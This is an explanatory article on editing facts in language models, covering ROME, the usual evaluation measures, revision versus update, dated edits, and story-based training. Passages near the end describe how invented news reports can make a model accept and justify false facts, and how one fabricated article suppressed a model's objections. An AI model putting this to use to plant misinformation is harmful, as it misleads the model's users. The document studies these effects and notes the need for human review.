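# When is a model edit correct? Specifying and evaluating knowledge updates in language models

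## What a model edit is and how it is usually scored

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. During training, the model also learns many facts, which are stored in its parameters, or weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output). A model edit is a targeted change to a trained model, intended to alter its output about one fact without the expense of retraining.

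People want to edit models partly because facts go out of date. Mitchell (2022), in *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, a Stanford lecture, showed T5, BART and GPT-3 all naming Theresa May as the British prime minister more than two years after she had left office. Edits can also correct answers that were never right. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, edited a model to give "Windhoek" instead of "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. Full retraining would fix both kinds of error, but it is very expensive. In Stanford Engineering's *How do we fix and update large language models?*, Mitchell describes the ideal as updating a model when the world changes, using less computation than training a new one.

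### The standard request

Most work on editing deals with facts in the form of triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit request supplies a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, and a new answer to replace the old one. For example, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, use the prompt "Beyoncé's latest album is" and change the answer from "Renaissance" to "Cowboy Carter". The format doesn't include the reason for the change, so correcting an old mistake looks the same as reporting recent news.

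Hase and colleagues then ask the edited model four more questions. The number of studio albums Beyoncé has released should now be eight, and her birthplace should still be Texas. The number of songs she has written has presumably gone up, but the edit request doesn't give a figure. Whether she has written a country album may or may not depend on the edit. A single prompt and answer don't explicitly specify any of these results, so whoever judges the edit has to decide what they should be.

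### How editing methods work

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new answer for a few steps. Some versions limit how far any weight may move. De Cao and colleagues trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to predict the weight change each request needs. Locate-then-edit methods look for the part of the model that holds a fact and rewrite the weights there. Other methods leave the weights unchanged, store new facts in an external memory, and add the relevant fact to the model's input when a question comes in.

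Pinter and Elhadad, in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, treat such retrieval as a separate approach with better defined objectives than direct editing. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) compares ten editing methods and also argues for supplying new facts as context. The success rates of several weight-changing methods fell close to zero when edits were made one after another.

The best-known locate-then-edit method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test a theory about where models store facts. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the subject's name with random noise, which usually made the model answer incorrectly. Then they restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". Apart from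 states just before the answer, those with the largest effect were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and most of that effect came from the feed-forward modules.

ROME treats the weight matrix $W$ of one such module as a lookup table. A key vector standing for the subject goes in, and a value vector carrying the subject's properties comes out. The method computes the key $k_*$ for the subject, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer, and replaces $W$ with

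$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

The new matrix sends $k_*$ to $v_*$ exactly and changes the table's other entries as little as possible in the least-squares sense. The matrix $C$ summarises those other entries. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys they collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model.

### The objective and its two lists

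Editing methods differ in machinery but share an aim, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write as

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\hat{\theta}} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_1\big(f_{\hat{\theta}}(q_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=n+1}^{n+u} L_2\big(f_{\hat{\theta}}(q_j), y_j\big) \right).$$

Here $f_{\hat{\theta}}$ is the model with candidate weights $\hat{\theta}$. The first sum is over questions $q_i$ with new answers $y_i$, and it grows when the model fails to give those answers. The second sum is over questions whose answers should stay the same, with the unedited model's outputs as the targets $y_j$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of preserving old answers relative to making the edit.

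The formula is precise once someone has drawn up the two lists, but an edit request supplies only the first entry of the first list. Rewordings of the prompt clearly belong in that list too. The consequences of the new fact presumably do as well, but nobody has specified which ones. The second list should contain everything the edit should leave unchanged, so nobody can complete it without knowing what the edit implies. In practice, researchers sample it from a background corpus such as Wikipedia, which is a reasonable approximation as long as the sample rarely involves the edited fact. But if the question about Beyoncé's album count is in the second list, the objective penalises the model for answering correctly.

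De Cao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they defined the task. Informally, they say that a prediction should change only if the input "is influenced by one of the revised facts". Formally, they require the new answer on the given input "while keeping all other predictions unchanged", with an optional set of rewordings that should change along with it. The two definitions disagree about every consequence of the edit, because the first allows the answer to a question about that consequence to change and the second forbids it. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) calls the missing boundary the "editing scope" and defines it as the set of inputs closely associated with the edit, but how closely associated an input must be remains open.

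### The usual measures

Evaluations use small samples of test prompts in place of the two lists. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates three of the measures with an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and the same edit can also illustrate the fourth.

| Measure | Test prompt | Wanted answer | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
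| Efficacy | The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome | reliability, success rate |
| Generality | The location of the Eiffel Tower is | Rome | generalization, paraphrase score, equivalence accuracy |
| Locality | The Louvre is in | Paris | specificity, neighborhood score, retain accuracy |
| Consequence test | The country the Eiffel Tower stands in is | Italy | portability |

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the exact prompt in the edit request. Generality is how often it gives the new answer to rewordings of that prompt, and locality is how well it preserves answers that should not change. A consequence test uses questions whose correct answers should change because of the edit, even though the edit did not state those answers.

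Two scoring rules are common. The stricter one counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. The looser one compares only the new object $o^*$ and the old object $o$. An edit succeeds if the model gives $o^*$ a higher probability than $o$, and a locality prompt passes if $o$ still has the higher probability. Under the looser rule, either test can pass even when the model gives a third answer a higher probability than both.

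Consequence tests cover several kinds of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives the example of an edit that changes who is President of the United States, after which the model should also name the new president's party. The survey also includes reversed relations, which give the object and ask for the subject. *EAMET* (2025) uses a test set that also includes aliases of the subject, which are closer to rewording than to inference.

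An edit can score perfectly on efficacy and still fail on such questions. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Of the ten methods in *Knowledge Updating?*, only WISE showed any portability, scoring about 10 out of 100.

### zsRE and CounterFact

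Two datasets supply most of the test prompts. The older one, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), was originally built to train systems that extract facts from text by answering questions about it, not to test model edits. For *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) paid crowd workers to write question templates, such as "What is x's alma mater?", for relations in the public database Wikidata. They kept 1,192 templates for 120 relations and filled them with names to produce more than 30 million examples.

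De Cao and colleagues adopted the dataset for editing because it included several human-written versions of each question, which they could use to test generality. Later researchers added a randomly drawn locality question to each record. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a rewording of the question, and a locality question about the date on which a "wave hill walk off" ended. In the version Meng and colleagues used, the facts to be installed are true.

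Meng and colleagues found that zsRE was not sensitive enough for their purpose. Its randomly chosen locality questions rarely detect damage, because an edit is most likely to spill over onto similar subjects. So they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each specifying a counterfactual edit, which installs a false fact. A false fact starts with a low probability, so it is harder to install than an answer that already has a moderate probability.

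One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings and ten locality prompts about other organisations that are in fact headquartered in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. Meng and colleagues found these organisations by searching Wikidata for subjects that share the relation (headquarters location) and the old object (Ankara).

The record does not directly test the edit's consequences. The closest it comes is a set of open-ended prompts, such as one about the restaurants around the university's headquarters. Meng and colleagues scored the model's continuations by how much their vocabulary overlapped with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that share the new object, here Glasgow. This score can detect a drift towards Scottish topics, but it cannot show whether the model now places the university in the United Kingdom, or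 whether it should still call the university Turkish.

Their results on 7,500 CounterFact records show why editors report several measures together. All figures are percentages under the looser scoring rule.

| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
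| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The three methods have similar efficacy scores. Plain fine-tuning often gave the new answer for neighbours that should have kept the old one. Constrained fine-tuning protected the neighbours better but often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both neighbours and reworded prompts. The unedited model, shown in the first row, already preferred the false answer on 22.2 percent of prompts and passed only 78.1 percent of the locality tests, so a locality score in the seventies means little change from the unedited model.

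The two datasets also use different prompts, with questions in zsRE and unfinished sentences in CounterFact. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested whether a model successfully edited with a fact in question form would also give that fact when completing a sentence, such as "Martha Neumark was born on". In 70 percent of cases it did not. A high zsRE score may therefore show that the model has learned to respond to a question format as much as that it has learned the fact.

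Both datasets remain standard. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) tested a new editing method on both, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) used CounterFact alongside QAEdit, a newer benchmark of ordinary questions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues) introduced QAEdit and found that existing methods succeeded on it 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports.

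### The claim that the goal is underspecified

Better prompts and stricter scoring would not settle which answers are right. Hase and colleagues argue that this problem is old. Researchers have justified editing methods by saying that a model should take in new information and keep its answers logically consistent. Philosophers call this task belief revision and study how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new.

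Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published the classical theory of belief revision in 1985. In it, an agent stays consistent by giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory and informational value. Philosophers have proposed many standards for identifying those beliefs but have not agreed on one. The theory covers only full belief, so degrees of confidence need a different, probabilistic treatment. Hase and colleagues conclude that if editing has the goals of belief revision, it also has the same unsolved problems, and that for many requests the desired behaviour of the edited model is not specified.

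Hase and colleagues sort the problems with model editing into three groups. The first concerns the definition of the task, where even an ideal judge with unlimited time might not be able to say what the model should output after a given edit. The second concerns benchmarks, where a right answer may exist but human annotators cannot reliably supply it, or where the question is too vague to have one. The third concerns whether language models have beliefs of the kind an edit could revise. The June 2024 preprint lists twelve problems, and the journal version lists thirteen under the same three headings.

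The argument depends on requiring consistency, and an editor could try to drop that requirement. De Cao and colleagues give a practical reason to keep all other predictions unchanged: a company may have tested and analysed its model's outputs at length before deploying it. This kind of stability is easy to define, but the edited model would output "Cowboy Carter" as Beyoncé's latest album and still give seven as her number of albums. Even the strictest editor also wants the answers to rewordings of the prompt to change, so some rule is needed for which questions are exceptions.

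## Stating what kind of change the edit reports

Whether a model should keep an old answer after an edit depends partly on the reason for the edit. Britain changed its prime minister in July 2019, so a model that still names Theresa May as the current one needs a new answer, but May is still the right answer for 2018. In the Namibian example, by contrast, the old answer "Namibia" was never correct, because Windhoek has been the capital for as long as Namibia has been a country. A developer might also want to change one reply and nothing else, and the edit request looks the same in all three cases.

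Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object in *History Matters* that editing methods overwrite the old answer whether it is outdated or was always wrong. Researchers in databases and belief change had distinguished these two cases three decades earlier.

### Revision and update

Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) distinguishes revision from update. Revision takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update brings beliefs up to date after the world has changed. One of their examples of an update is the database instruction "increase Joe's salary by 5%", which doesn't imply that Joe's old salary was a mistake. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the 1985 theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson describes revision, and that its rules need drastic changes to fit updates.

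Katsuno and Mendelzon's best-known example, which *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) retells, involves a book and a magazine. We know that exactly one of them is on the floor, and then we learn that the book is. If someone has looked and told us what was there all along, the magazine cannot be on the floor. In their version, however, a robot has just put the book there on command. The magazine may already have been on the floor, and the robot did not move it, so we don't know whether it is there now.

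Let $b$ mean that the book is on the floor and $m$ that the magazine is. At the start there are two possibilities, $b \wedge \neg m$ and $\neg b \wedge m$. Revision by $b$ eliminates the possibility that conflicts with $b$ and keeps $b \wedge \neg m$. Update by $b$ changes each possibility into what it would become once the book is on the floor. The possibility $b \wedge \neg m$ stays as it is, while $\neg b \wedge m$ becomes $b \wedge m$. Both results remain possible, so update leaves open whether the magazine is on the floor.

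Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the general rule. For beliefs $K$ and a reported change $\varphi$,

$$\mathrm{Mod}(K \diamond \varphi) = \bigcup_{\omega \models K} \{\omega' \models \varphi : \omega' \leq_{\omega} \omega'' \text{ for every } \omega'' \models \varphi\}.$$

$\mathrm{Mod}$ is the set of situations that fit the beliefs, and $\leq_{\omega}$ ranks situations by how close they are to $\omega$. For every situation the agent considered possible, the rule finds the closest situations in which $\varphi$ is true, and pools the results. Revision instead uses one ranking for the whole set of beliefs and keeps only the most plausible situations in which $\varphi$ is true.

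Calling a change an update still leaves some choices open, including which update operator to use. Suppose two objects are off the floor and a robot is ordered to put at least one of them there. One standard operator minimises change, so its result is that exactly one object is now on the floor. *Compositional Belief Update* shows that another operator allows for both objects being there.

Dating each belief removes much of the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes a proposal, also from Katsuno and Mendelzon, to store each belief as a pair $\langle p, t \rangle$, meaning that $p$ holds at time $t$. "Exactly one of the two is there" is then a belief about time $t_1$. A report of what was there all along adds $\langle b, t_1 \rangle$, and it follows that the magazine was not there at $t_1$. The robot's action adds $\langle b, t_2 \rangle$,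 which implies nothing about the magazine at $t_2$.

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern say they think it is somewhat misleading to describe revision as being for static worlds, because it is the truth values of the sentences that must stay fixed. "The block is on the table" can change from true to false, but adding a time, as in "At time 0 the block is on the table", fixes its truth value. They prove that if every sentence in an update problem is dated this way, the problem meets all the requirements for revision except a complete ranking of the possibilities, which some later versions of revision don't require.

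Most prompts in editing datasets are undated. "The Eiffel Tower is in" refers to the time of asking, so the new answer doesn't indicate when it became true. A dated prompt such as "Since March 2026 the Eiffel Tower has been in" would leave the tower's location in 1900 unchanged.

### When the kind of change is unclear

Sakama and Inoue, in *An abductive framework for computing knowledge base updates*, doubt that anyone can always distinguish revision from update. In their example, birds fly unless something is wrong with them, a broken wing counts as something wrong, and Tweety is a bird with a broken wing. Then someone sees Tweety flying. The statement about the wing has to be removed, but the wing may have healed or may never have been broken. Because the sighting fits both explanations, Sakama and Inoue do not strictly separate the two kinds of change.

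They are right about an observer who has only the sighting. The objection is weaker for someone writing an edit request, who normally has a source that usually makes clear whether something happened or someone was mistaken. The two explanations also differ on whether Tweety could fly last week, but that question never comes up because the bird rules contain no dates. An editor who does not know the answer can mark that question as undetermined and still score the questions about today.

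The relation being edited often determines whether an edit can report a change in the world. No event can now change where Beyoncé was born or which country cricket comes from, so an edit to either can't report a recent change. Officeholders, headquarters and latest albums do change, so an edit to one of them may report one. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues raise a similar point against Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update, which require that any consistent description of the world can turn into any other. If the beliefs include that someone is dead, one may want an update to "alive" to fail, because a report that the person is alive would have to be a correction.

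Some news calls for both revision and update. In another case from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, a woman goes to bed when the lawn is dry and wakes up believing it still is. When she sees that it is wet, she revises her belief about this morning and infers that it rained overnight. She then updates her other beliefs with the effects of rain, so she now expects the road to be wet too. A model whose training data ended before an election is in much the same position. Its answer about the present is wrong because of an event that happened after the data ended.

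The distinction comes up again when someone wants to reverse an edit. Sakama and Inoue describe a person who reserves a concert seat, cancels it because of a client meeting, and then hears that the client is ill and the meeting is off. The reservation does not come back by itself, though they show that one rival system for updating logic programs would restore it. If there had never been a meeting, and the person had misread the calendar but not yet cancelled the seat, the reservation would still stand. Similarly, withdrawing a mistaken report that the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome should restore all the old answers. If the tower did move and has since returned to Paris, the edited model should still place it in Rome for the time in between.

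### One edit, three answer keys

In an invented example, an editor submits the request "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and two edited models answer ten questions. The table gives three answer keys. The first applies if engineers dismantled the tower this year and rebuilt it at full height in central Rome. The second applies if the tower has always been in Rome and earlier sources were wrong. The third applies if the editor wants to change only the entry for the tower's city.

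| Question | Model A | Model B | Key: tower moved | Key: always in Rome | Key: city record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is it in? | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy | Italy | Italy | France |
| Which city was it in in 1900? | Rome | Paris | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| What is the nearest river? | Seine | Tiber | Tiber | Tiber | Seine |
| Which fair was it for? | Paris 1889 | Paris 1889 | Paris 1889 | undetermined | Paris 1889 |
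| Who built it? | Eiffel | Eiffel | Eiffel | Eiffel | Eiffel |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Is it the tallest structure in Paris? | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Is it visible from the Trocadéro? | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| How tall is it? | 330 m | 330 m | 330 m | 330 m | 330 m |
| **Score of Model A** | | | 6/10 | 6/9 | 8/10 |
| **Score of Model B** | | | 10/10 | 8/9 | 6/10 |

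Each model gives the same answers in every column, but its score depends on what kind of change the edit reports. If the tower moved, Model B answers every question correctly. If the tower was always in Rome, Model B loses a point for placing it in Paris in 1900, and Model A gains a point for an answer that would be wrong if the tower had moved. If only the city record changes, Model A scores higher than Model B.

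The middle key omits the question about the fair because the 1889 exposition took place in Paris. A tower that had always stood in Rome might have been built for another fair, or for none, and the edit request gives no reason to prefer either. A strict scorer could also remove the question about the builder, since it isn't obvious that Eiffel would have taken a job in Rome. Model B would still be ahead, 7/8 to 5/8.

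The record-only key is inconsistent because it puts the tower in both Rome and France, but it is close to De Cao and colleagues' formal definition of the task.

The usual measures would not distinguish the two models. Both output "Rome" for the edited prompt, "Italy" for the consequence question and "Paris" for the Louvre, so they score the same on efficacy, the consequence test and locality. Their answers differ only on the questions about the year 1900, the river, the tallest structure and the view from the Trocadéro. Adding those questions to a benchmark helps only if its designer has also chosen an answer key, because the correct answers to six of the ten questions depend on the kind of change.

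### Edits that keep answers about the past

The question about 1900 has its own line of research. Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called ATOKE from YAGO, a knowledge base that draws mainly on Wikipedia. It contains 8,820 chains of facts with start and end years, such as the successive heads of the United States government. For each chain, they found the most recent fact that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) could recall, edited in the next fact, and asked the model about both. The questions specified time either by year or with words like "previous".

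Yin and colleagues tested ROME; its successor MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers; and MEND, which uses a hypernetwork. They added dates to the editing prompts so that the methods had the information needed to distinguish the two periods. The last three rows below use METO, a repair they propose. All figures are percentages of correct answers after a single edit.

| Method | Current fact, with years | Past fact, with years | Past fact, "previous" |
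|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| MEND with METO | 83.3 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| ROME with METO | 100.0 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.4 | 30.3 | 24.3 |

ROME looks flawless if only the left-hand column is considered. METO first asks the model for its existing answer, then edits in the old and new facts together with their dates. It also trains the model to supply the dates, such as by completing "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". With METO, the three methods get between 16 and 30 percent of the past answers right, but MEMIT's score on the current fact falls by 13 points.

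Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, offer an explanation for the failure. They repeated the noise-and-restore experiment behind ROME on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, but scrambled the subject words and the time words separately. In layers 4 to 8, where locate-then-edit methods write, the model's internal state at the subject's last token was nearly the same whatever the date in the prompt (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). The date affected the answer in later layers. For a weight change $\Delta W$ and the keys $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ that the two dated prompts produce,

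$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}}\| \leq \|\Delta W\| \cdot \|k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}\|,$$

and the last factor is close to zero. ROME stores one value under one key, so the question about 2018 and the question about today retrieve the same thing.

Their method therefore gives up on storing two values. It searches for one adjustment $\delta$ to the stored value that works for every date, and relies on the later layers to tell the dates apart:

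$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_{\text{old}} L_{\text{old}} + L_{\text{bare}} + \Omega(\delta).$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ penalises wrong answers for dates after the change, and $L_{\text{old}}$ those for dates before it. $L_{\text{bare}}$ favours the new answer when the prompt has no date, and $\Omega$ limits side effects. Huang and colleagues report that, on a new benchmark of 22,708 records dated to the day, their method beats the best competing method on LLaMA-3 by up to 23.3 points in temporal consistency and 33.7 points on undated prompts. To check that the edited model was using the dates, they cut the attention routes that carry date information through layers 2 to 8. Temporal consistency fell from 74.0 to 23.0, while the undated score did not change.

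The three-part target works well for a change in the world, as in the prime minister example. It would do harm if the edit were a correction, as with Namibia's capital, because $L_{\text{old}}$ would train the model to repeat the mistake for earlier years. Some news doesn't fit in a triple. For example, ATOKE includes edits that only extend a fact's dates, as when Joe Biden is still president a year later, and leave the subject, relation and object unchanged.

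### Supplying a story with the edit

A request could also describe what happened. The EVEDIT benchmark uses event descriptions, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, build a training method around invented news stories. They start from the observation that edited models often state the new answer and then take it back. After an edit that replaced Nicola Sturgeon with Humza Yousaf as head of the Scottish government, one model called Yousaf the current head, then added that he was not First Minister and that Sturgeon was.

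They call the frequency of this behaviour the self-refutation rate. A second language model reads each response and flags it if it meets three conditions: it asserts the new answer as true, it explicitly denies that answer, and it never returns to it. Some prompts ask the question directly. Others offer the old and new answers as options and ask the model to describe the subject as well, which brings up related facts. The rate is

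$$\mathrm{SRR} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}|}{|\mathcal{D}|},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the edits for which the model gave the new answer to a direct question, and $\mathcal{E}$ contains those among them with at least one flagged response. A rate of 30 percent therefore doesn't mean that 30 percent of responses contradict themselves, and asking more questions per edit can only push the rate up. Each editing method also has its own $\mathcal{D}$, so two methods' rates may cover different facts.

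Li and colleagues tested whether damage from editing was to blame by forcing an unedited model to begin its response with "The answer is" and the new answer. The test facts were mostly false ones from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Qwen-2.5-7B refuted itself on 95.6 percent of the edits, but on only 6.6 percent when the prompt also included a story explaining the change. Li and colleagues conclude that self-refutation is a structural flaw of inserting isolated facts, and that models need a causal account of why a fact changed.

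The 95.6 percent figure can be read more simply as the model correcting false sentences in its own output. In one example, the forced opening made Kelly McGillis a citizen of Austria, and the model then retracted this and identified her as American. In another, the opening named James Henry Breasted, an Egyptologist who died in 1935, as the founder of Singularity University, which dates from 2008. The model retracted that too and named Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil. Both retractions are right. Nobody had changed the model's weights or given it any evidence for the false claims, so most users would want it to correct them.

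The experiment shows a flaw in editing only if an edit does little more than force the opening words. Li and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happens, citing work in which edited models had learned shallow shortcuts, but their own results suggest otherwise. On the same Qwen model and the two-step part of the benchmark, four established methods had self-refutation rates between 25.9 and 30.8 percent, far below the forced model's rate. Only WISE, at 74.5 percent, came near it.

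Self-refutation is more clearly a fault when the new fact is true. On MQuAKE's set of real-world changes, existing methods had self-refutation rates of 4.2 to 33.7 percent. But the models' training data probably included many of the new facts, since the unedited Qwen answered 60.8 percent of the two-step questions correctly.

The drop to 6.6 percent is also hard to interpret, because the stories contain more than a cause. Li and colleagues had a language model write them as news reports, with instructions to invent a plausible reason for the change and present the new answer as the only truth. A checking model rejected any report that failed to deny the old answer outright. The story that attributes U2's album *The Unforgettable Fire* to ABBA has a Stockholm dateline, describes rediscovered master tapes and quotes an ABBA biographer saying "The evidence is irrefutable". In another, a football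 history museum issues a formal directive about the word "halfback". A reader who trusted such reports would change their mind because of the experts and documents, regardless of the causal explanation. Separating these effects would require testing the authoritative details and the causal explanation in separate stories.

The stories also differ in the kind of change they describe. Yousaf takes office after a resignation and an election, which is an update. In the cricket story, newly found documents from the 1790s show that the sport is Australian. This is a revision, because the story explains why people had been wrong about cricket, not how cricket changed. Part of the stories' benefit may come simply from making clear which kind of change the edit reports. Comparing them with short labels such as "this changed in March 2023" or "earlier sources were mistaken" would be a simple way to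 test this.

The training method, CODE, is meant to produce the effect of the story without showing it each time. The original model is given the story and writes out its reasoning on the edited question, and a copy is trained on the best of those answers. The copy then answers without the story, and further training moves its word-by-word probabilities closer to those of the original model given the story. The results below are percentages for two-step questions about false facts.

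| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B: accuracy | LLaMA-3.1-8B: self-refutation | Qwen-2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B: self-refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.3 | 24.2 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| EMMET | 18.5 | 22.9 | 34.0 | 25.9 |
| CODE without the story | 14.8 | 22.7 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| CODE | 67.0 | 6.5 | 75.3 | 5.8 |

These are large improvements over the best existing method that used no extra multi-step training data, which reached 35.0 percent accuracy on LLaMA and 34.0 percent on Qwen. The row without the story shows that nearly all of the accuracy on LLaMA depends on the story, whereas on Qwen the training procedure alone produces most of the accuracy and the story mainly prevents self-refutation. With extra training data, CODE's self-refutation rate fell as low as 1.8 percent. A rival method, CaKE, was more accurate on Qwen's two-step questions (87.8 percent against 77.3), but its self-refutation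 rate was 28.6 percent. On the real-world changes, CODE's self-refutation rate was 0.5 percent for both models.

CODE also teaches the model an invented explanation for the edit. When Li and colleagues added "Why?" to the questions, the model gave the intended reason for over 91 percent of successful real-world edits and for 66 to 87 percent of the false ones. The ABBA model's answer was that archival material and legal documents had settled the matter. An editor who wanted to change only one record would therefore also get a model that cites invented evidence. Li and colleagues warn that people could use the method to plant convincing misinformation, and they call for human review of the inputs. They also note that real changes come with real reports, which could replace the invented ones.

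### Missing sources, and whether to accept every edit

Unlike a real report, the standard edit request has no author or date. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context. Their example is a request to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London". A person who heard this would consider who said it, what the conversation was about and whether there was any evidence. The source might be an engineering firm announcing a relocation, a publisher correcting a guidebook or a novelist describing a setting. In the novelist's case, no belief about the real tower should change. The source can determine which answers are correct after the edit, and it also affects how confident the model should be.

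Friedman and Halpern show that the classical theories of revision and update both assume an observation carries no information except that its content should be believed, which they consider a strong assumption. Someone trekking in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston has learned something about Boston, and perhaps also that Nepal has cable television. Similarly, a request to change a model's answer about a person's criminal record is evidence that someone disputes the record, whichever answer is correct.

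Both theories also require success, meaning that after taking in $p$ the agent believes $p$. Efficacy is the same requirement for a model edit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories that drop it. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a claim that contradicts its beliefs only if the claim has more epistemic value than the beliefs it would displace. Screened revision protects a set of core beliefs and turns away anything inconsistent with them. Credibility-limited revision starts from a set $C$ of credible sentences:

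$$K\,?\,p = \begin{cases} K * p & \text{if } p \in C,\\ K & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $K * p$ is ordinary revision, and a sentence outside $C$ leaves $K$ unchanged. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of a claim and reject the rest.

Refusing edits conflicts with corrigibility, the property of letting humans change a system's behaviour even when the system has an incentive to resist. Hase and colleagues say that a fully corrigible language model would accept any edit to its beliefs. If everyone trusted some new finding, we would want the model to adopt it no matter how strongly it contradicted what the model had already learned. But a model that accepts any edit will also accept falsehoods from anyone able to submit them.

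The conflict is smaller than it looks, because claims reach a model by different routes. An edit to the weights comes from someone with access to the parameters, and the method computes the new weights whether or not the request is credible. ROME, for example, has no step that could reject an edit moving the Space Needle to London. Any screening has to happen beforehand, so the set $C$ amounts to a list of approved requests or trusted sources that people maintain. Claims in a conversation can come from anyone, so it makes sense for the model to assess whether they are credible. Chatbots already do this unevenly. Hase and colleagues cite a study in which people persuaded chatbots of some false claims but not others.

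Adding text to the prompt blurs this line, since an operator's correction and a stranger's hoax can arrive in the same form. The 6.6 percent figure, for example, means that one fabricated article nearly eliminated Qwen's objections to false claims. This is good news for an operator who wants to supply new facts as context, but not for anyone worried about manipulation. An evaluation could separate the two cases by giving the model the same claim from a source it should trust and from one it should not, and reporting both acceptance rates.

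Screened revision would protect a model's most central beliefs from editing. Hase and colleagues want to be able to edit those beliefs, at least in tests, because a tool that works on the hardest cases should work on easier ones. They accept that methods may not need to handle some extreme requests, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Their example of a hard case is an edit saying that the moon is made of cheese. If the moon were made of cheese, the history of the solar system would be different in ways nobody can list, and the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. An editor can check that the edited model says the moon is made of cheese, but has no known correct answer to check what it says about the Apollo samples.

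## Working out what must change as a logical consequence

Even for an ordinary edit, logic can show that a model's beliefs are inconsistent but not which one to drop. Suppose an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Inferring that the tower is in Italy also requires the premise that Rome is in Italy, which the edit request doesn't contain. The conclusion then conflicts with the model's existing belief that the tower is in France.

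### What minimal change leaves open

The 1985 theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, usually called AGM after their initials, treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that includes everything its members imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three operations on this set. Expansion, $K + p$, adds $p$ and whatever then follows. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and keeps the result consistent. The usual definition builds it from the other two:

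$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

The agent first stops believing that $p$ is false and then adds $p$. In the first step, the agent aims for minimal change, which means losing no more beliefs than necessary. AGM sets six basic conditions, called postulates, for an acceptable revision, but it doesn't specify which beliefs to drop.

| Postulate | What it requires of $K * p$ |
|---|---|
| Closure | It contains everything it implies |
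| Success | It contains $p$ |
| Inclusion | It contains nothing beyond what $K$ and $p$ together imply |
| Vacuity | If $p$ is compatible with $K$, the agent adds $p$ and loses nothing |
| Consistency | It is consistent, provided $p$ is |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs give the same result |

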